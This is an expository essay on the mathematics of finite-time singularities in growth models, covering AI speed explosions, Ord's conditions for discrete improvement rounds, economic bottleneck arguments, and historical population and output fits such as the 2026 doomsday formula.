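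Felten used chess to cast doubt on the intelligence explosion, as Thorstad later did. In his second post on the CITP blog, he calls Elo the natural measure of skill and notes that ratings rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argues, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time t would then be roughly t log t, barely more than linear. But if this intelligence is measured on a scale like Elo, the corresponding odds would grow faster than any exponential.

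Taking logarithms does not remove a singularity. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t) equals 100 when t is 0.99 and a million when t is 0.999999. Its natural logarithm is only 4.6 and 13.8 at those times, but it also exceeds every finite level before time 1. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time.

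Measures that are not similar can disagree. Ord's example is the *mean time between failures*, the average time for which a system works before it makes a mistake. If this goes to infinity on some date, the system's reliability simply reaches 100 percent, and nothing else need become infinite. Suppose a system now gets 90 percent of its tasks right, so that it completes ten tasks per failure on average. The table compares two ways in which it might improve:

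| Year | Reliability rises by one point a year | Tasks per failure | Failure rate halves every year: reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 | 99.69% | 320 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 | 99.98% | 5,120 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite | 99.99% | 10,240 |

In the first case, reliability rises in a straight line, so the number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 10. In the second, as with the self-driving cars, the remaining gap to perfect reliability shrinks by a fixed share every year, so the number of tasks per failure grows exponentially.

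Physicists call a singularity that results from the choice of measurement a *coordinate singularity*. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that changing coordinates removes this singularity but not the one at the centre. Ord's reliability example is also a coordinate singularity. He warns that several measures of AI could behave this way, including the length of tasks a system can complete. A perfect score on a narrow range of tasks would make such a measure infinite, even if the system lacked other abilities, such as learning from experience.

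### How modellers read a singularity

Like Sandberg, Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite, even if a model has a singularity. The usual view is that the equation will stop describing the real process before the predicted date of the singularity, because something the model leaves out will become important.

Some economists have rejected such equations. Sandberg describes a paper in which a plausible theory of knowledge must meet two conditions: knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date, and it was never zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge grows in proportion to a power of itself, a power above 1 breaks the first condition, and a power below 1 breaks the second because the curve reaches zero when traced far enough back. Only a power of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both. Sandberg objects that this assumes the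 equation holds for all time, which nobody should expect of a simple model of a complicated process. He compares growth models with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also have singularities. Physicists take these to show where the theories stop applying, and still use them everywhere else.

A quantity A that starts at 1 and grows at speed A²(1 − A/1,000,000) has a ceiling of 1,000,000, but at first it grows almost as if its speed were A², which would make it infinite at time 1. It passes 10,000 at time 0.9999, as the pure hyperbola does. At time 1, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, the quantity is at about 87,000. By time 1.00002 it has passed 99 percent of its ceiling, and it then levels off. The hyperbola is therefore accurate over a 10,000-fold increase, and its singularity gives almost exactly the right date for the end of rapid growth. Sandberg quotes a similar reading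 from Johansen and Sornette, who fitted such curves to population and economic data. They held that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

The date is less informative if growth is limited in some other way. For example, a cap on the percentage growth rate would turn the hyperbola into an exponential, perhaps long before the predicted date. The quantity could then keep rising long after that date. Ord thinks such a cap is likely because each round of AI improvement takes some minimum amount of time.

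## Halving the time each step takes

Some writers have used repeated halving to argue for a singularity. In the convergence objection, every step takes the same time, but each makes half as much progress as the last. In what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", the time halves instead, while the progress per step stays the same. If the first step takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many steps fit into four years. This argument requires premise 4 of the objection, that steps have a minimum duration, to be false. Whether it works depends on how short a round of technological improvement can become.

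### The speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an early version of this idea in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), in which computing becomes cheaper rather than faster. He assumed that computer scientists halve the price of computing every four years. Once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of that community, the price would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would bring the price down faster still.

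In his model, c is the size of the community and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1, and R is yearly spending:

c′ = Rx

x′ = 0.173cx

The community grows by whatever the budget buys, and computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. (The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years while c is 1.) Together, the equations give

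c′ = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite on a definite date for any budget above zero. If R is 1, meaning a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, that date is less than five years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth it is about 21.5 years away, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

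Solomonoff predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years, not that the number of scientists would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, since this had so far required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

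The best-known version, which Chalmers quotes, comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research. When AI systems do the research and run on the computers they design, each doubling lets them do the next two years' work in half the time:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start | Speed | Time left until year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
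| 2 | 1 year | 3 | 4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 | 6 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 | 3 months |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024 | 1.4 days |

The time left halves with every doubling, as does the distance left to the traveller in the objection. The traveller never arrives because each halving takes a whole day. Here each halving takes half as long as the one before, so all of them are complete by year 4.

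Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as independent, but he also combines them. If each round produces a machine that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Nearly all of the gain in intelligence comes at the end. After ten rounds, with a day and a half to go, the machines are only 2.6 times as intelligent as people. The 49th round, which takes them past 100 times the human level, would have to take about 0.2 microseconds, the time light needs to travel 67 metres. Chalmers thinks the process might push speed and intelligence to their physical limits.

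When Yudkowsky presented the argument on a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness and that the claim about doubling needed a more detailed argument. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the scenario was not plausible as a forecast, because nothing justified extending the doubling time forever or assuming that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He had meant it to illustrate feedback. Once technology can improve the researchers, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone.

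The scenario also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. This is false for chips, since Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of transistor numbers took about 14 percent more researchers than the last. But a speed explosion could still happen if the work grew at that rate. Successive doublings would take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years instead of 4. The total becomes infinite only if the work at least doubles each time, because the extra work then cancels out the extra speed.

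A more serious problem is that faster computers may not make chip designers proportionally faster. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998. He writes that progress, measured in transistors added per year, would not slow to anywhere near its 1998 pace. Human engineers do much of their thinking without a computer. An AI engineer does all of its thinking on one, so its speed would depend much more on the computer's, but a faster chip still would not speed up the factory that makes the next one.

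AI systems might do some of the research before they do all of it. Moravec considered this the most realistic case in his 1999 equations. In this case, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute in proportion to their speed. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then fourteen years before the singularity computers contribute less than 1 percent as much as people do, and progress looks like ordinary exponential growth. Computers contribute just over half as much as people three years before the singularity, and more than nine times as much three and a half months before it. A long record of steady exponential progress therefore does not rule out a speed explosion.

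### Improvement in rounds

Solomonoff and Moravec used continuous equations, in which every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that this hides the important fact that AI systems improve in discrete rounds. A system has to help design a better chip or training method, and somebody has to build or train the result, before the improvement can contribute to the next round. He compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to reach the microphone. With AI, a step might last months or years.

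Suppose a system at level A gains A² in each round. Starting from 2, its level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes a year, the system passes three million in four years. The continuous equation A′ = A², with the same starting point, reaches infinity after six months. With yearly rounds, the level would stay finite on every date even if the gains were larger, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum.

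A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and that depends on the *generation time*, the time one round takes. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the generation times, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on are the gains, Ord proves that there is a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition;
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … exceeds every finite level, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

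If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds are finished by any given date, so the level is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the level never rises by more than that sum, however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds are finished by a definite date, and the level passes every finite value before then.

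The Zeno condition fails if generation times are fixed or cannot fall below some minimum above zero. Generation times that halve satisfy it, but so do some that shrink more slowly. In a generalised version of the speed explosion, the first generation of computers takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the design times shrink like the harmonic series (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) and have no finite sum, so the condition fails.

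A system must meet both conditions to have a singularity, however far it exceeds one of them. Ord gives the example of a system that grows extremely fast, with its level multiplied by 2^A in every round, but has no singularity because its generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Another system gains only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but its nth generation time is 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster than 1/n. It reaches a singularity after about 100.6 units of time. After half that time, it has gained only about 69.

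### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

People who track technology usually report doubling times, and it is easy to assume that a doubling time that keeps halving leads to a singularity. But doubling time combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. Over one round, it is

D = T / log₂(growth factor)

where T is the generation time and the growth factor is the level after the round divided by the level before it. A one-second round that doubles the level has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it.

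Now suppose every round takes one year, and the level grows 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the next, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. The doubling times are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months. They shrink in the same proportions as the steps of the speed explosion, and on a graph they would seem to head for zero. But after ten years the level is 2^1,023, a number with 308 digits, and the process can go on forever without the level becoming infinite. The doubling time halves once a year here, whereas in the speed explosion it halves with every doubling. The 12-month doubling happens once, the 6-month doubling twice, the 3-month doubling four times and so on, so each set takes a full year.

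This growth is superexponential, and Ord concludes that when improvement comes in rounds, we should by default expect superexponential growth without a singularity. In continuous models, such growth occurs only in a narrow range of equations between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

### A floor of one week

Suppose the speed explosion goes exactly as Yudkowsky described, except that no doubling can take less than a week. The first seven doublings take 2 years, 1 year, and so on down to about 11 days. By then just under four years have passed and the computers are 128 times as fast. The next doubling would take less than six days without the limit, but it takes a week, and so does every doubling after that, so growth is exponential from then on.

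On the date when the singularity was due, the computers are 256 times as fast as at the start. Other minimum times give different results:

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 16 |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| 1 week | 256 | About 10^18 |
| None | Passes every finite level | No value |

Any minimum on the time a step takes rules out the singularity, but a short minimum still allows enormous growth until the process reaches another limit. With a minimum of a year, there is hardly an explosion. In practice, the length of the shortest possible step therefore matters more than whether the step times would add up to a finite total without a minimum.

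Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of AI improvement can already take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. But this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains probably run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, could take decades.

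Retraining models, for example, sets such a minimum. Suppose each new generation needs three months of training, and the research for it takes nine months at first but half as long each time after that. The rounds take 12 months, 7.5 months, 5.25 months and so on, but never less than three. In a 2025 study that Ord discusses, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered systems that also speed up their own training. If each round shortened training by 10 percent, training would take 30 months in total and research 18, so infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But after 100 such reductions, a training run would have to finish in about three and a half minutes. Eth and Davidson did not suggest that these improvements could continue forever. Retraining could still allow a long acceleration, since a training run would take about 11 days even after 20 reductions.

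Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases:

- *Phase 0*: people do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
- *Phase 1*: AI takes over more and more of the work, rounds become shorter, and growth is superexponential.
- *Phase 2*: the rounds are about as short as they can be, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
- *Phase 3*: AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off like a logistic.

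This sequence assumes that each round improves the system by a constant percentage. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear. Ord also warns that progress can be dangerous without following an unusual curve. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, every year would bring a decade of progress.

### Can infinitely many rounds be over?

Even if physics set no minimum, one might doubt that infinitely many rounds could ever be finished. Philosophers call a task with infinitely many steps in a finite time a *supertask*. In *Tasks and Super-Tasks* (1954), James Thomson argued that some supertasks are impossible, using the example of a reading lamp. Someone switches the lamp on, switches it off after one minute, on again after another half-minute, off after a quarter-minute more, and so on. Thomson asked whether the lamp would be on or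 off after two minutes.

Thomson argued that the lamp cannot be on at the end, because every time someone switched it on, they switched it off again. It cannot be off either, because they switched it on at the start, and every time they switched it off, they switched it on again. Since the lamp must be either on or off, he concluded that nobody could complete the task.

Paul Benacerraf found the gap in this argument in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics* (1962). Every press of the button happens before the two minutes are up, and Thomson's instructions determine the lamp's state only during that time. The lamp can be either on or off after two minutes without violating the instructions, so they are not contradictory.

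Similarly, a speed explosion does not determine the state of the world in year 4. Suppose odd-numbered generations use one chip design and even-numbered ones use another. Every generation appears before year 4 and none is the last, so the schedule does not determine which design is in use when year 4 arrives. It does not even imply that the computers are infinitely fast by then, because they could all break down at that moment without contradicting anything the model implies about earlier dates.

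Zeno's runner is a different case. Atalanta gets as close as one likes to the bus stop before the minute ends, and because bodies move continuously, she must be there when it ends. No similar principle gives a value to a speed that has passed every finite level. A forecast of infinite intelligence after the singularity, or of a complete merger between humans and machines, therefore needs support from outside the growth model. The model's lack of a value in year 4 also does not establish Vinge's prediction horizon, which is a limit on what people can foresee.

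### Does AI research feed back strongly enough?

A speed explosion could stop accelerating long before it reached any minimum time if AI research became harder too quickly. Economists model this with an equation from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, which Ord sets out:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort among researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

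AI changes the result because technology can supply its own researchers. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the number of chips, the amount of AI labour is CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed number of chips, growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 19 percent less time than the last. If β is 1, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

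Solomonoff suspected that large machines would avoid duplicated effort. In an afterthought to his 1985 paper, he suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far better than people can through speech. That would put λ above 1 and make an explosion easier. Ord points out that the equation may also be too cautious because it includes only gains in efficiency, while real AI research can make systems more intelligent too.

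Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that better software alone would have about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress. The figure is about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for greater chip production alone. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they concern whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. According to Ord, rounds of software improvement are much shorter than those involving new chip-making technology, so the software loop, though the least likely to sustain acceleration, could also be the fastest.

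Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much AI progress would accelerate if AI could fully automate AI research. They considered how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. They gave a 60 percent probability that more than three years of AI progress at the current pace would happen in one year, which would be a large acceleration but nowhere near a singularity.

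*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Together, these feedbacks can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Ord counts this among the continuous models, which have no minimum generation time. His theorem suggests reading the result as a forecast of a period of superexponential growth rather than of a literal singularity.

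### Weak links

The main economic objection is that some tasks will stay slow and hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". In their model, every task is essential, and an abundance of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. Even if an economy could do every task but one infinitely well, the remaining task would limit its output.

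How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, infinite productivity in tasks that account for a share s of the economy multiplies total output by only

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. Infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Infinite productivity in half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. If 95 percent of tasks were infinitely productive, output would be 3.6 times as high, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improved at the other 5 percent.

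The history of computing is consistent with this. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In slides for a talk with the same title, Jones notes that a phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as users of a computer chip had in the early 1970s, yet information technology still earns only a few percent of US income because prices fell so fast.

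Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures in which AI automates both production and research, and Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". If automation continues as it has in American private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the faster scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

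These forecasts depend on uncertain measurements. To estimate how quickly tasks had been automated in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over by various dates. From this measurement, which they call "heroic", they infer that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. Growth in their model explodes if a measure of total feedback exceeds 1, and even in the slow scenario its value is 0.95.

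The assumption about substitution explains much of the gap between these results and the six-year singularity. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by Davidson and his co-authors, reports that growth becomes explosive in their model when AI automates 13 percent of tasks, but acknowledges that this figure rules out bottlenecks. It assumes that σ is 1, so that more of one task can always make up for less of another. If AI becomes a million times as productive at tasks that account for 13 percent of costs, total output grows sixfold when σ is 1, but by only about 6 percent when σ is 0.3.

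Davidson and his co-authors reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone, so the dispute is largely about how soon that will happen. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers, so *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario.

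Weak links in the economy need not prevent an explosion in AI. Software could improve very quickly while house building and nursing stayed slow, with little effect on total output. An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research has weak links of its own. If AI systems can do all the thinking, the remaining slow parts are experiments, training runs and chip production, which also set the minimum generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training that rewards models for answers a computer can check.

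## Singularity dates fitted to history

Some researchers have looked for a singularity in the historical record. They take figures for population, economic output or major events, fit a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and read the date off the curve. The best-known of these dates is 13 November 2026.

### Friday the 13th

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals usually multiply more slowly when they are crowded, because they compete for food. The authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people might do the opposite. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards that keep numbers down. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, which makes growth hyperbolic.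 The best fit was

N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population in year t. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. At 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the population is infinite. The authors gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the population was due to double by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018. Computer speed follows the same pattern in the speed explosion.

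| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| October 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 13 October 2026 | About 2,000 | 8.3 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says that the population began to fall behind around 1993, although Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994. The shortfall then grew quickly. By 2020, the formula required growth of 14 percent a year. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto's *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025) puts the actual increase from 2020 to 2023 at about 75 million people a year, which is slightly less than 1 percent.

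The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in the 1960s, which nobody knew when the article appeared. Von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears attributes the boom mainly to falling death rates, especially among children, and less to the number of births. Death rates could not keep falling at that pace, and people then began to have fewer children. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

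It is unclear how seriously the authors meant the forecast. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", yet they defended their calculations when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work absurd. They also proposed avoiding doomsday by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to SciTechDaily, the rate is now slightly below half that level. The population is still growing because people also live longer.

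Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that they discussed threats including superintelligent computers, and whether warning of a catastrophe helps prevent it. If a warning does prevent a catastrophe, its forecast turns out to be false. But falling birth rates are not evidence that this warning worked, since parents had many other reasons to have fewer children.

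### More people, more ideas

The 1960 article assumed that a larger population grows faster, without explaining in detail why. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that inventing something costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population.

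The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. When better technology raises incomes above subsistence, the population grows until each person's share of the land is so small that incomes fall back. Technology therefore determines how many people the land can support. Putting the two halves together gives

p′/p = gp / (1 − α)

where p is the population, p′/p is its growth rate, g is each person's research productivity, and α measures how strongly output depends on labour rather than land. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2.

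Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from 1 million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of estimates gave figures between 0.50 and 0.82 percentage points. Kremer did not use the result to forecast a date, but a simple projection from the 1990 population would reach infinity in about 2026, as the earlier formula did.

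He explained why that would not happen. In a fuller version of the model, the population cannot grow fast enough to cancel out all the income gains from better technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children and population growth slows. The slowdown was already visible in 1993, so he was explaining it rather than predicting it.

Kremer also found evidence for the mechanism without relying on the shape of a curve. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. The inhabitants of Flinders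 Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but five regions are a small sample, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate.

The same feedback can work through economic output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, describes an economy with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, which produces one unit of goods a year. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input then triples to six units, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

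This loop requires some of the extra output to become extra people, or something else that can do their work. This happened for most of history because better harvests fed more children. In the last century or so, people in most countries have become richer and had fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change explains why growth accelerated over ten thousand years but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150 years. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume.

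### Dates that move

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated the 1960 exercise with population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output and several stock-market indices. A simple hyperbolic curve put the population singularity in 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, which fitted the fluctuations in the data better. This gave the date they settled on, 2052, give or take ten years. The date was fairly stable when they left out a few of the earliest or latest figures, but not when they used only the data up to 1970.

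Johansen and Sornette thought it remarkable that fits to population, output and share prices all gave about the same date. The agreement between population and output is weaker evidence than it seems, because the output series came from the economist Brad DeLong, who filled a gap in the records by inferring output from population growth (Hanson 2000). The stock-market fit also implied that the Dow Jones index would reach 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to treat that figure with great caution. The index began 2026 at less than half that level.

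Roodman fitted world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, using a model that includes random shocks such as plagues and wars. In the fitted model, the growth rate rises roughly with the 0.55th power of output, a weaker feedback than Kremer's but still enough to produce a singularity. The median date for the singularity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The random shocks can shift the date by thousands of years. When Roodman simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BC, the economy exploded by 3000 BC in one of them and had not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

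Bellina and colleagues fitted some of the same kinds of data again:

| Year of study | Data | Date of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Population up to 1958 | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| 2001 | Population up to 1998, plain curve | 2078 |
| 2001 | Population up to 1998, with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 years |
| 2020 | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 years |
| 2025 | World output, AD 700 to 2018 | 2048 |
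| 2025 | Population, AD 1000 to 2020 | 2084 |

The estimates for output are close together, but the date from the plain population curve has moved from 2026 to 2084. The later data include more of the slowdown, so the curve rises less steeply. The margins of error are much smaller than this change. Bellina and colleagues calculate a margin of less than a year for 2084, but that margin assumes the formula is correct. Roodman's estimate of a 1 in 10^69 chance that output will never explode likewise assumes that his model is correct, although growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts, and growth in the nineteenth century was faster.

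Johansen and Sornette think the date could still be useful as a sign that something will change. They regard the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the start of a transition to a new regime, about eighty years before the singularity and only 4 percent of the way back through their record. But on this interpretation it is hard to see what would count against the theory, because continued acceleration would fit the curve and a slowdown would be the predicted transition. Bellina and colleagues add that these models contain no limits on resources or anything else that could slow growth, so their dates cannot show when such limits will take effect. They also calculate growth in separate steps, as Ord does, and find that the singularity disappears.

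### What Charlemagne could have predicted

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their method by estimating how accurate it would have been in the past. With the population figures available in his time, they wrote, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues retell this as if Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time, but the original figures are margins of error. The blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* claims that even an ancient Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods would have predicted a date in the early twenty-first century.

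Kremer's population figures do not support this. If growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, two population figures are enough to determine the date, because one divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The results depend heavily on who makes the forecast and which figures they choose:

| Forecaster | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Predicted singularity |
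|---|---|---|---|
| An Egyptian in 1000 BC | 14 million in 3000 BC | 50 million | 222 BC |
| A Roman in AD 1 | 50 million in 1000 BC | 170 million | AD 418 |
| Charlemagne in 800 | 50 million in 1000 BC | 220 million | 1329 |
| Charlemagne in 800 | 170 million in AD 1 | 220 million | 3517 |
| Napoleon in 1800 | 170 million in AD 1 | 900 million | 2219 |

Charlemagne's two forecasts are more than two thousand years apart because the population grew quickly before AD 1 and slowly after it. The blog post uses economic output instead of population, but most people lived close to subsistence before 1800, so estimates of output mostly follow estimates of population. Fitting a curve to more than two figures would make the forecasts less erratic. It would barely improve the Egyptian's forecast, because the population had grown tenfold in the previous four thousand years and seemed on course to become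 infinite within centuries.

The ancient figures are also very uncertain. McEvedy and Jones, whose estimates Kremer and many others use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) argues that such data are too poor to establish that growth has been hyperbolic, and rejects the claim that the growth rate has been proportional to the size of the economy. Roodman replied in the comments that the curve reaches infinity as long as the growth rate rises with some positive power of output, so strict proportionality is not the important question.

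Roodman is right about the mathematics, but the record might not follow a single smooth curve. Hanson described it as a series of exponentials: hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Such a series has no singularity, and three jumps give little indication of when a fourth might come. But according to Johansen and Sornette, Hanson also found that the same output figures lie reasonably close to a curve with a singularity in 2050, so the data are consistent with both descriptions. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, seems fair in calling the fit with accelerating growth "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

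### Lists of great events

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" uses major events instead of population or output. Bellina and colleagues attribute a similar list to him and Modis, with 27 milestones from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet. Agriculture began 11,000 years ago, the wheel and writing appeared 4,907 years ago, and democracy 2,437 years ago. The gap between milestones shrinks from about 6,000 years to about 2,500, and to about 300 by the Industrial Revolution.

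Critics object that people remember recent events better and consider them more important. Someone in the year 1000 might have listed events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years earlier, and someone in 2000 might have done the same. The gaps between events would halve in both lists, and each list would converge on the date it was written.

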